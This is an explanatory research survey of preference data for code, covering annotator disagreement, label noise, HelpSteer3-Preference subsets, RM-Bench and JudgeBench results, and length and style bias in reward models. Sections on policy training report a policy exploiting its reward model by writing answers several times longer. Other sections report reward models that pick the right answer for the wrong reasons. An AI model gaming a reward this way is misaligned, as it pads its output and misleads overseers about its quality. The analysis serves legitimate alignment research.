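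A project can often find out why its annotators disagree. If one of them may have made a mistake, a reviewer can check by running the code on the disputed input. If the guidelines are unclear, rewriting them and collecting new labels should increase agreement, as Nakamura and colleagues found with political texts. If annotators still disagree but each makes the same choice again weeks later, the cause is probably taste.

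Written reasons are of limited use unless a reviewer can check them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some justified the choice with details from the answer they had rejected. The participants were crowd workers reading unfamiliar text, not programmers, but a programmer's vague reason for a choice could easily be made up afterwards too.

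### Giving skilled annotators more weight

A project can estimate each annotator's skill instead of counting votes equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from 1979 that needs no known answers. For each possible true preference (response 1, response 2 or a tie), the method estimates how often each annotator chooses each option. It then uses those estimates to work out the most likely true preference for every pair, re-estimates the annotators' skill from the result, and repeats until the estimates settle.

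Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and prefers response 1, while two who are right 60% of the time prefer response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of response 1 are (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6). This gives an 89% probability that response 1 is better, even though two of the three annotators preferred response 2.

The method's weakness is that it infers skill from agreement with other people. If most annotators test only lists of odd length, it will tend to rate the faulty median function as better and the annotators who found the bug as unreliable. Control items would correct this. The method also needs many labels per person. In MultiPref, most of the annotators with the lowest estimated skill had labelled very few pairs, and the average HelpSteer3-Preference annotator also labelled few.

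The measured gains from weighting are modest. Huang and colleagues trained policies on MultiPref with DPO. Weighting raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard from 43.7 to 46.6, but just dropping the pairs on which annotators felt least confident raised it to 45.2. Weighting lowered a Qwen model's score from 78.2 to 77.1. It also classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so part of its benefit may come from leaving out doubtful pairs.

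*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting annotators by how consistently they answer when a pair comes back later, in a different order or with different wording, rather than by how well they match the consensus. This rule would count a programmer who always dislikes heavy commenting as reliable even if most colleagues disagree, but it would also count a programmer who always misses the same bug as reliable.

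*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each annotator. A weight of 1 means the label reflects the true preference, 0.5 that it carries no information, and 0 that it is reversed. The method works with a single label per pair, but it relies on most comparisons being correct, so it too could treat a rare correct label as noise.

### Training on the disagreement itself

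The simplest way to keep information about disagreement is to train on every label instead of only the majority's choice. If two annotators prefer response 1 and one prefers response 2, the Bradley-Terry loss over all three labels is lowest when the model gives response 1 a two-thirds probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

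*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to preference strength. Its reward model learns thresholds that divide the gap between two responses' scores into zones such as "slightly better" and "better", and assigns a probability to each possible label. Developers then don't have to decide in advance that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". On held-out data, the predicted strength was within one level of the annotator's choice about 85% of the time. Developers could in principle train such a model on all five of the labels +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, without discarding the dissenting ones.

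A single score for each response still can't distinguish two equally good responses from two that divide people sharply. *Diverging Preferences* found that Bradley-Terry models, even when trained on every label, gave similar score gaps to pairs that divided people and pairs on which people agreed. It therefore trained models to predict both an average score and a spread for each response. If two responses' average scores are one point apart, about 98% of people should prefer the higher-scoring one when the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only about 69% should when the standard deviation is 2.

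On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one divisive pair and one that annotators agreed on, it identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model did so 45.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An accuracy of 61.5% is enough to help choose which pairs need more labels, but too low to replace asking several people. MultiPref's prompts were general, and for code the spread would reflect both differences in taste and bugs that only some annotators found.

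### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random mistakes shrink the gap between two responses before they reverse the ranking. Suppose 75% of careful annotators would prefer response 1, and some share of the labels is then flipped at random:

| Labels flipped | Share of labels for response 1 | Score gap that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 |
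| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Wrong labels can narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for the better and worse responses with little loss of accuracy, because the better response keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The average score gap halved with 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Razin and colleagues showed that a narrower gap gives the policy a weaker signal.

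Which pairs were mislabeled mattered even more. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This supports giving slight preferences less weight, but doing so doesn't help when annotators miss a bug and confidently choose the wrong program.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels flipped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. Its scores also followed answer length more closely than before. The experiment understates the total noise, because Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time.

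Estimates of noise in real datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flagged as suspicious 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences. These are not true error rates, since the program can flag a legitimate minority view and miss a mistake that most annotators share.

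More data can make up for random labelling errors. In simulations with 300,000 comparisons, about a third mislabelled, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that reward models still improved with size in much the same way as with clean labels. They probably needed more comparisons for the trend to show clearly, though. The simulated errors were independent, so the result doesn't extend to mistakes that annotators share.

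## How technical preference data differ from general conversation data

HelpSteer3-Preference makes it possible to compare technical preferences with preferences about general conversation, because one project collected both on almost the same form. The subsets differ in more than their subject, however:

| | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | WildChat | WildChat | ShareGPT | ShareGPT |
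| Supplier of annotators | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Translated |
| Special requirement | None | Relevant degree | Software engineering experience | Fluency in the language |
| Extra instructions | None | None | Assess comments and coding style | Penalise answers in the wrong language |

STEM and General make the fairest comparison. They share a source of prompts, a supplier and a set of instructions, and their annotators live in nearly the same mix of countries. A difference between them probably comes from the subject or the annotators' expertise. A difference between Code and General could also come from the prompts, the extra instructions or the annotators' locations.

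### The reasons annotators gave

Wang and colleagues looked for keywords linked to five qualities in the annotators' written reasons. A reason counted towards correctness if it contained any of 21 words, such as "accurate", "error" or "missing", and it could count towards several qualities.

| Share of reasons with a keyword for | General | STEM | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
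| Coherence | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Length or detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% |
| Complexity | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Helpfulness | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| Average length of a reason, in characters | 228 | 223 | 247 |

The method misses many relevant reasons. "Response 2 returns 3.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and crashes on two numbers" is entirely about correctness but contains none of the 21 words. The list lacks "bug", "fails" and "compile". Its words come from the 500 most frequent in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference project, which left out coding prompts, so the undercount is probably worst for Code. The method also counts some reasons that aren't about correctness. "Response 1 is easier to understand" counts because "understand" is on the list, and a complaint about missing comments counts too.

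Longer reasons have more chances to contain a keyword. If keywords appeared at an even rate throughout the text, shortening the Code reasons to the General average would lower their correctness figure from 55.1% to about 52%. Length could therefore explain about half of Code's lead over General, but it can't explain STEM's lead, because the STEM reasons are slightly shorter than the General ones.

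STEM's 13-point lead on correctness is the clearest difference that subject matter can explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more in STEM than in tasks such as writing a story. Annotators' expertise may also contribute, since people with a relevant degree may notice more errors. A project could separate these two explanations by having the same annotators judge both kinds of prompt.

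The Code figure for length and detail is harder to explain by the subject itself. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the instruction to check for sufficient comments, and the higher figure for complexity to the instruction about coding style. Programmers without these instructions might have mentioned length, detail and complexity less often.

### Length and formatting

In all three subsets, the preferred responses are longer on average and contain more formatting:

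| | General | STEM | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation before the response, in characters | 2,545 | 2,588 | 3,343 |
| Preferred response, in characters | 1,803 | 1,785 | 2,285 |
| Rejected response, in characters | 1,659 | 1,614 | 1,914 |
| Extra length of preferred responses | 8.7% | 10.6% | 19.4% |
| Extra list items in preferred responses | 14.3% | 18.0% | 31.8% |
| Extra bold text in preferred responses | 52.2% | 43.3% | 64.7% |

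Conversations in Code are probably longer because users often paste in the program they want to change. Their source doesn't seem to be the cause, since HelpSteer2-Preference also drew on ShareGPT, without its coding prompts, and its conversations averaged only 711 characters before the response. The two projects may have selected conversations differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a nearly fivefold gap. Code responses are long too, because they typically contain both a program and an explanation.

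The 19.4% length gap between preferred and rejected Code responses is about 0.31 standard deviations of response length, compared with 0.15 in STEM and 0.11 in General, so the greater overall length of Code responses doesn't fully explain it. With 8,857 Code comparisons, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small difference between STEM and General could easily be.

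Even so, the Code gap may be due more to the instructions than to programming. Only the Code annotators had to assess whether a response had enough comments, and comments add characters. The published figures don't separate comments from working code and prose, but the dataset is open, so a researcher could remove the comments from both responses in each pair and measure the gap again. If it fell to around 9%, close to the General figure, comments would be the likely cause.

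Annotators may also have preferred long responses for their completeness, since a program that handles more cases usually needs more lines. The tie rule can't explain the gap, because it favours the shorter response. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these pairs can learn to favour length, and a policy can then exploit this by writing longer responses.

Most of the apparent difference in formatting disappears after adjusting for length. Per 1,000 characters, preferred responses have about 10% more list items than rejected ones in Code, 7% more in STEM and 5% more in General. They have about 38% more bold text in Code, 30% more in STEM and 40% more in General, so the difference in Code is no larger than in General. These rates are approximate because the character counts for Code include code blocks, while the formatting counts leave them out because a # sign there can mark a comment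 instead of a heading.

### Strength of preference

Preferences in the STEM and Code data are about as strong as in the General data, although technical preferences might be expected to be stronger because the guidelines tie strength partly to correctness. In all three categories, the combined labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. On the scale from −3 to +3, their standard deviations are 2.04 for General, 2.06 for STEM and 1.92 for Code, so Code preferences are slightly weaker than General ones.

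The Multilingual labels cluster near zero instead, with a standard deviation of 1.70. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements than Translated did, or that the Multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT. The second explanation is weaker because the Code prompts also came from ShareGPT but produced strong preferences.

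HelpSteer2-Preference also had labels clustered near zero, with a standard deviation of 1.72. Although it covered general requests, its preference strengths differ more from those in the General subset than the Code or STEM strengths do. How a project selects prompts and trains annotators can therefore affect preference strength more than whether the subject is technical. A developer who combines datasets shouldn't assume that "much better" means the same in each one, especially if the training loss gives those labels three times the weight.

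### Choices in a chat window and in an editor

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that coding made up about 7% of the comparisons in Meta's preference data for Llama 3, and general English about 82%. Coding responses averaged about 463 tokens, against 271 for general English. Responses on reasoning and tool use averaged only 130, so long answers are typical of coding but not of technical work in general.

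All these labels come from paid annotators, who usually judge answers to other people's requests. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded choices that programmers made while writing their own code. Its extension for the VS Code editor shows two completions, one above the other, in random order. The programmer presses Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and the extension counts this as a vote. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes. The median vote took seven seconds.

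The extension offered more than 4.5 million suggestions, or nearly 400 for every vote. A programmer who dislikes both suggestions can keep typing, which leaves no preference label. The data therefore contain few comparisons between two poor suggestions. People also voted less often when suggestions took longer to appear.

Coding tasks in an editor also differ from those in a chat window. All items in Copilot Arena include existing code, and most require the model to fill a gap within it. Only 40% of coding prompts in Chatbot Arena include code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap. The median input is only slightly longer in the editor, at about 1,600 characters compared with 1,400 in chat, but the longest 5% of inputs exceed 18,000 characters in the editor and 7,800 in chat.

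The ranking of models in the editor had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. This suggests that votes on coding chats predict programmers' choices in an editor better than votes on general chats do, but neither is a close substitute. With at most ten models to compare, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

Chi and colleagues found that the type of programming task affected preferences much more than the language did. When they compared front-end and back-end work with algorithm problems, 31.1% of the models' win rates against each other changed substantially. When they compared Python with other languages, only 6.7% did. HelpSteer3-Preference sampled its Code prompts by programming language, which doesn't guarantee a balanced mix of tasks.

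Preferences about length also depend on the setting. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) analysed about 500 choices from each of three settings: editor completions, requested edits and coding chats. They had a language model compare the two answers in each pair on a list of criteria, then used regression to estimate how much each criterion influenced the choices of people and of model judges. In coding chats, people preferred shorter explanations, while the model judges preferred longer ones.

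This doesn't necessarily contradict HelpSteer3-Preference. Its length figures include the program and its comments, so a preferred response could have a longer program and a shorter explanation. Chatbot Arena users also judge answers to their own questions, so they may already know the background. They were not told to assess comments.

In completions and edits, people cared more than the judges did about clear, explicit code. For example, one programmer needed a function that counts how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than today's. They chose the version that set the first day's value explicitly, while five of eight judges preferred the version that left it out. The median completion was only about a fiftieth as long as the median chat answer.

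### Choices between coding agents

People now also compare agents that build or change whole projects. By 9 February 2026, they had cast 143,756 votes on 40 models in Code Arena, a website for such comparisons, according to Arena (2026).

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,858 votes cast in July 2026, each between two websites built from the same request. The median website had 1,540 lines of code, and the median time before voting was 188 seconds. The study excluded ties and votes that took less than one minute or more than ten, so the typical time across all votes may be different. Three minutes isn't enough to read two programs of that size, so most voters must have relied on how the websites looked and worked.

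Reward models trained on about 20,000 earlier votes support this interpretation. A model given the full code matched 69.7% of people's choices, and one given only recordings of an AI agent using the websites matched 69.0%. In a separate experiment on 3,327 pairs of games, a reward model given only the opening image matched 64.4% of choices, and one given the whole recording matched 69.3%. Since guessing would match 50%, the opening image provided most of the information the reward model could use.

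Votes like these help train a reward model to judge a game's controls or a page's layout. They provide little evidence of maintainability or security, because voters seldom notice either in a few minutes of using a website. The paid Code annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference judged much shorter programs and had to consider comments and style, so their labels measure different qualities from the votes.

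Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) describes a way to compare agents on the user's own project. In the company's Windsurf editor, two agents with hidden names work on the same request, and the user chooses a winner. The next request builds on the chosen response, so the user has a reason to judge it on more than a first impression. The tasks include finding bugs, running commands and answering questions about existing code.

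Unlike Copilot Arena, Windsurf shows the faster answer without waiting for the slower one. After 40,000 votes in one week, Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reported that speed often decided the choice when the first answer was good enough. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model, beat Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro did better with low reasoning than with high. Cognition has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a fast coding model, which also ranked well.

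The final results of Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), which closed on 30 June, are more mixed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at an Elo score of 1,098 and Grok Code Fast 1 last at 911. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means Opus would win about 75% of comparisons between them. Speed can still decide a close choice, so a project that trains on such votes should record how long each answer took. Otherwise, a reward model given only the code would have to attribute a preference for the faster agent to something in the code.

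## What training on technical subsets does to a reward model

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different subsets of the data, each starting from the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model trained only on Code ranked code less accurately than the one trained only on STEM, even though programmers labeled the Code subset, and the STEM subset is smaller and leaves out tasks that involve non-trivial code. How to interpret this result depends largely on the two benchmarks used to measure it.

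### What RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem it addresses. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

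RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 on safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. For each code prompt, GPT-4o wrote several programs, and unit tests identified one that worked and one that didn't. Because one model wrote both, a reward model can't choose by recognising a stronger model's style. The original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then made a plain-text version and a concise version of each. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three settings:

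| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that scored responses only on style would get every easy comparison right, get every hard one wrong, and guess on the normal ones. A score below 50% on hard comparisons therefore means that style misleads the model more often than not. Such scores were common in 2024. The top model at the time, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 46.6% on hard comparisons overall and 30.7% on the hard code ones.

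Style varies much less in the code answers than elsewhere. The formatted version of a correct program averages 664 tokens (word fragments) and the concise version 503. In mathematics the averages are 720 and 319, and in chat 423 and 40.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests correctness without varying the style. It has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. The coding problems come from programming contests. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team kept the problems it solved only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't solve a problem consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

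Early scalar reward models could hardly judge these programs. Four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested got 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, the same as guessing, and the fifth got 23. But o3-mini, a language model that reasons before answering, got all 42 right at its highest effort setting, so the pairs can be judged correctly.

### Scores by training subset

The pair counts below include ties, which Wang and colleagues left out of training. The easy and hard scores are from RM-Bench and cover all its fields, not only code.

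| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 66.8% | 59.5% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 69.3% | 66.7% | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| All four | 40,476 | 66.1% | 71.4% | 89.4% | 71.9% |
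| All except Code | 31,619 | 68.4% | 71.4% | 88.0% | 69.3% |
| All except STEM | 35,558 | 66.6% | 61.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| All except General | 21,838 | 66.2% | 61.9% | 91.2% | 64.9% |

A reward model trained only on the STEM subset scored 3.0 points higher on RM-Bench code and 11.9 points higher on JudgeBench coding than one trained only on the Code subset. Leaving the Code subset out of the full mix raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1% to 68.4%.

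Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks and the labels measure different things. Both benchmarks test only correctness, and RM-Bench's code prompts come from a collection whose solutions often lack comments, as contest solutions do. The Code annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. If so, the labels may be a good guide to the code people want to work with, which neither benchmark tests. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the Code subset with datasets about correctness, but haven't tried it.

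Other rows of the table make it harder to blame the Code labels. The highest RM-Bench code score, 69.3%, came from a mix that includes Code. Leaving out Multilingual raised the score by more than leaving out Code did, and leaving out STEM or General also raised it very slightly. On JudgeBench coding, leaving out Code made no difference. The experiments don't include a model trained on only General and STEM, which would be the most informative comparison.

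Training on the Code labels also led to a higher RM-Bench code score than training the same starting model on any of three other preference datasets. Those datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference, led to scores between 60.6% and 63.7%.

### Whether style explains the result

The Code-only model had the highest easy score in the table and the lowest hard score. The gap between them is 41.8 points, compared with 20.5 for STEM, so the Code-only model was much more responsive to style, as the paper's explanation predicts. The data also fit that explanation, since the length gap between preferred and rejected responses is nearly twice as large in Code as in STEM.

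However, the easy and hard scores are weak evidence about code in particular. The published figures match an average that weights every prompt equally, and 17% of those prompts are about code, while 73% are about mathematics or safety. Most of the hard comparisons that the Code-only model got wrong therefore probably contained no program to comment on.

The scores for each field suggest that the Code-only model learned a general preference for long, formatted answers, not just for commented code. It scored 3.0 points below the STEM model on code but 8.5 points below it on mathematics, where the formatted answers are more than twice as long as the concise ones. If comments were the main cause, the gap should have been largest on code. Chat doesn't fully fit this pattern, because its answers vary most in length but the model was only 3.6 points behind.

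The JudgeBench results point to a more specific problem with code. The Code-only model scored 72.0% across all 350 pairs, the best result for any single subset, while the STEM model scored 68.9%. Labels from programmers evidently hadn't taught the Code-only model to disregard correctness in general. Its low coding score could still come from comments, since the same model can comment one program more heavily than another.

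A researcher could test this by removing the comments from both programs in each benchmark pair and scoring them again. If the Code-only model scored as well as the STEM model, comments would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the labels might be less accurate, for example because annotators missed bugs.

### Five programs out of 42

JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 percentage points. The STEM model's lead of 66.7% to 54.8% is a difference of five pairs, 28 to 23. A score of 23 out of 42 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 69%.

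Both models judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat sharper, but not enough to show that the STEM model is better. The evidence would be strongest if the STEM model was right on every pair the Code model got right, plus five more. The models would then disagree on only those five pairs, and two equally good models would split five to nil, in one direction or the other, one time in 16.

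RM-Bench has more code prompts, but the nine comparisons for each prompt involve the same two underlying programs. The standard error of a code score would be about 1 point if those nine results were independent, and about 3 points if they tended to be right or wrong together. The differences of 3.0 and 2.3 points that make the Code subset look harmful could therefore be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues' model selection adds more uncertainty. For each training set, they tried three learning rates, which control how far each step changes the model, and evaluated checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. For a set the size of Code, that means roughly 30 candidates. If they used benchmark results to choose among these, each reported score is partly due to good luck, and a different checkpoint could easily have scored a few points higher or lower on code.

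The selected Code model had also trained for fewer steps, 50 compared with 60 for the selected STEM model. The batch size was the same, so the Code model had learned from about a sixth fewer comparisons. The STEM model, which did better, had therefore trained on more comparisons even though its subset was smaller.

The two subsets also differ in where the prompts came from, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that labels from programmers automatically make a reward model better at telling working code from broken code, but they don't establish that such labels do harm.

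### What the policy learned from the reward

Wang and colleagues also tested the three policies from their Arena Hard comparison on WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied requests from real users. A language model scores the answers. All three policies started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained with what the team calls the English reward model (trained on General, STEM and Code), one with the Multilingual reward model, and one with an older NVIDIA reward model.

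| Reward model used | Coding score | Characters per answer | Headings | Bold markers | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.7 | 3,790 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| English | 62.0 | 13,133 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Multilingual | 54.7 | 3,607 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 57.6 | 4,154 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 18.3 |

With the English reward model, the policy's coding score rose by 10.3 points, to slightly above GPT-4o's 60.5. Averaged over all WildBench answers, not only the coding ones, its answers became about three and a half times as long and contained 16 times as many headings. Answers on two other benchmarks grew by similar factors.

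Responses in the training data were typically much shorter. Even in Code, preferred responses averaged only about 2,300 characters. The reward model had learned that the longer of two answers of ordinary length is usually better, and its scores evidently kept rising well beyond the lengths it was trained on, so the policy kept writing longer answers. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. At about four characters per token, the average answer used 80% of that limit, so some answers were probably cut off.

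RM-Bench had given a warning of this behaviour. The following figures show how often each reward model preferred a concise correct answer to a wrong one in each style:

| Wrong answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Detailed | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Detailed and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The English and Multilingual reward models were equally good at finding the correct answer when both answers were short. Making the wrong answer longer lowered the English model's score by 24.8 points and the Multilingual model's by 6.4, and adding formatting as well caused a much smaller further drop. In the Multilingual data, preferred responses are only 3.6% longer than rejected ones, and the policy trained on it wrote slightly shorter answers than before.

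It is hard to say how much of the coding gain reflects better code. The older reward model raised the coding score by 5.9 points with only 10% more text, and the Multilingual one raised it by 3.0 with less text, so training on preferences can improve coding scores without long answers. The English reward model added a further 4.4 points, but its answers were three times as long as the older model's. The judge was a language model, and Mittal and colleagues found that such judges prefer longer explanations in coding chats, while people prefer shorter ones. A fair test would have programmers compare answers of similar length.

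Wang and colleagues partly defend the long answers. When a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the policy also explained the notation, recommended software for playing the tune and gave tips on composing. A beginner might welcome this, and other readers can skip it, which takes less effort than asking a follow-up question. The argument is weaker for code, because someone who wants a median function to paste into a program gains little from a guide to statistics and has to find the function among the headings.

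Differences in training may also have contributed to the growth in length. The policy trained with the English reward model collapsed after about 140 steps at the higher of two learning rates, so Wang and colleagues used the lower rate for it and selected a checkpoint from step 430. The other two policies were trained at the higher rate and their checkpoints came from steps 90 and 100, so they had fewer steps in which to learn to exploit whatever their reward models scored highly.

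None of these policies shows the effect of the Code labels alone. Code supplied only 27% of the English reward model's pairs, and General supplied 58%. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy with the Code-only reward model. That model's easy and hard scores suggest that such a policy would write even longer answers, but they don't show whether its programs would work more often.

### Generative reward models and code

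Generative reward models, which write an assessment before scoring, did much better on both code tests. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings and strength of preference, with a penalty for each point of error.

| Reward model | Training data | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | General, STEM and Code | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| Generative | General, STEM and Code | 74.7% | 85.7% |
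| Generative, average of 32 assessments | General, STEM and Code | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Generative | HelpSteer2-Preference | 73.9% | 81.0% |
| Generative | All four subsets | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Generative, from a model without reasoning training | All four subsets | 61.0% | 45.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the starting model. All but the last of the generative models started from a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama that NVIDIA had already trained to reason. When the team started from ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead, the generative model scored below chance on JudgeBench coding. HelpSteer2-Preference contains no coding prompts, yet a reasoning model trained on it came within two correct JudgeBench pairs of the one trained on General, STEM and Code.

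Careful reasoning about a program therefore seems to help more with correctness than any choice of preference data does. But training the generative model on General, STEM and Code took 2,074 hours on an eight-GPU machine, while training the scalar model took 24. Wang and colleagues didn't train a generative model on Code alone, so nobody knows whether reasoning would remove that subset's apparent disadvantage.

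### Rewarding the reasons as well as the choice

Most of these experiments use only the labels and ratings, but HelpSteer3 annotators also wrote their reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned those reasons into checklists of individual points and used them to train a generative reward model. The model's reward was the product of two scores, one for making the right choice and one for giving reasons that matched the checklist.

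In the median pair, response 1 is correct and response 2 is well commented but faulty. The checklist might include response 2's faults, such as "returns 3.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4" and "crashes on a list of two numbers". Suppose a reward model picks response 1 because response 2 looks cluttered. It would get the full reward if it were trained on the choice alone, but no reward if the reward were multiplied by how well its reason matches the checklist.

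The project compared this method with training on the choice alone, keeping everything else the same, and found a large gap on code. It concluded that rewarding only the choice doesn't teach "a reliable notion of code correctness". Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model's final choices stopped following from its reasoning.

Two other projects from 2026 measured how a reward model's reasons change during training. They share a lead author and used the same four preference datasets, so they are not fully independent. Both trained their models on reference reasons written by a language model, and used HelpSteer3 mainly to check the results against human judgement.

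*RightDiff* trains a model to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion and chooses a winner. Its reward is

reward = (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) × (matched reference points / all reference points)

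A model that chooses correctly and finds two of three reference points gets 0.67, and partial matches earn partial credit. To prevent cheating, the formula counts only as many of the model's claims as there are reference points, and each claim can match only one point. Without the limit on claims, the model learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, which gave it more chances to match.

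*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks each criterion separately. Its reward model writes its own criteria and judges which response is better on each. A second, smaller model is given the two responses and a single criterion, but not the overall choice, and judges which response is better on that criterion. The reward model earns part of its reward by agreeing with the smaller model. A reward model that prefers response 1 overall and rates it better on every criterion therefore loses reward on comments if the smaller model judges response 2's comments to be better.

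Both projects tested their models on HelpSteer3 pairs at three stages:

| Training | *RightDiff*: accuracy | *RightDiff*: right choices without the right reasons | Chen and colleagues: accuracy | Chen and colleagues: criteria judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 10.8% | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Rewarded for the choice only | 75.1% | 22.5% | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Rewarded for choice and reasons | 77.7% | 4.6% | 76.7% | 65.8% |

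In both cases, rewarding only the choice raised accuracy a little and made the reasons worse. On RM-Bench, which tests pairs where style can mislead, *RightDiff*'s overall accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8% when only the choice was rewarded, and rose to 76.1% when the reasons counted too. A team that measured only accuracy on pairs like its training data would have missed the decline.

The human evidence in these tests is indirect, because a language model from the Qwen family prepared the reference reasons in both projects. Chen and colleagues started from the annotators' written feedback and used the same model to decide whether the reasons matched. Their reward models are also Qwen models, which could make the matches look better than a person would judge them.

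The two projects' 8-billion-parameter models scored 63.2% and 64.2% on RM-Bench code, below the 65.5% of the much larger Code-only scalar model, and neither project reports how much its method improved results on code specifically. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is therefore the best evidence that written reasons help with code. It is also the only one of the three to train on what annotators wrote, which strengthens the case for collecting specific reasons.

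### Reducing length and style bias

Giving a reward model separate scores for correctness and verbosity, then ignoring the verbosity score, can stop length from counting directly, but it doesn't give the model the ability to find a bug. Liu and colleagues tested this approach in RM-Bench with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model that outputs several scores. Its correctness score separated good answers from bad ones on safety, where one answer typically refuses and the other doesn't, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

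A policy trained by DPO can also serve as a reward model, scoring an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Liu and colleagues found that when both kinds of model were trained on the same four preference datasets, the DPO models were 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate on RM-Bench than ordinary reward models. When the scores ignored the starting model's probabilities, the DPO models did worse than ordinary reward models on every dataset. Comparing with the starting model may cancel some of the preferences that model had before training. These accuracies combine easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they don't show that style bias decreased.

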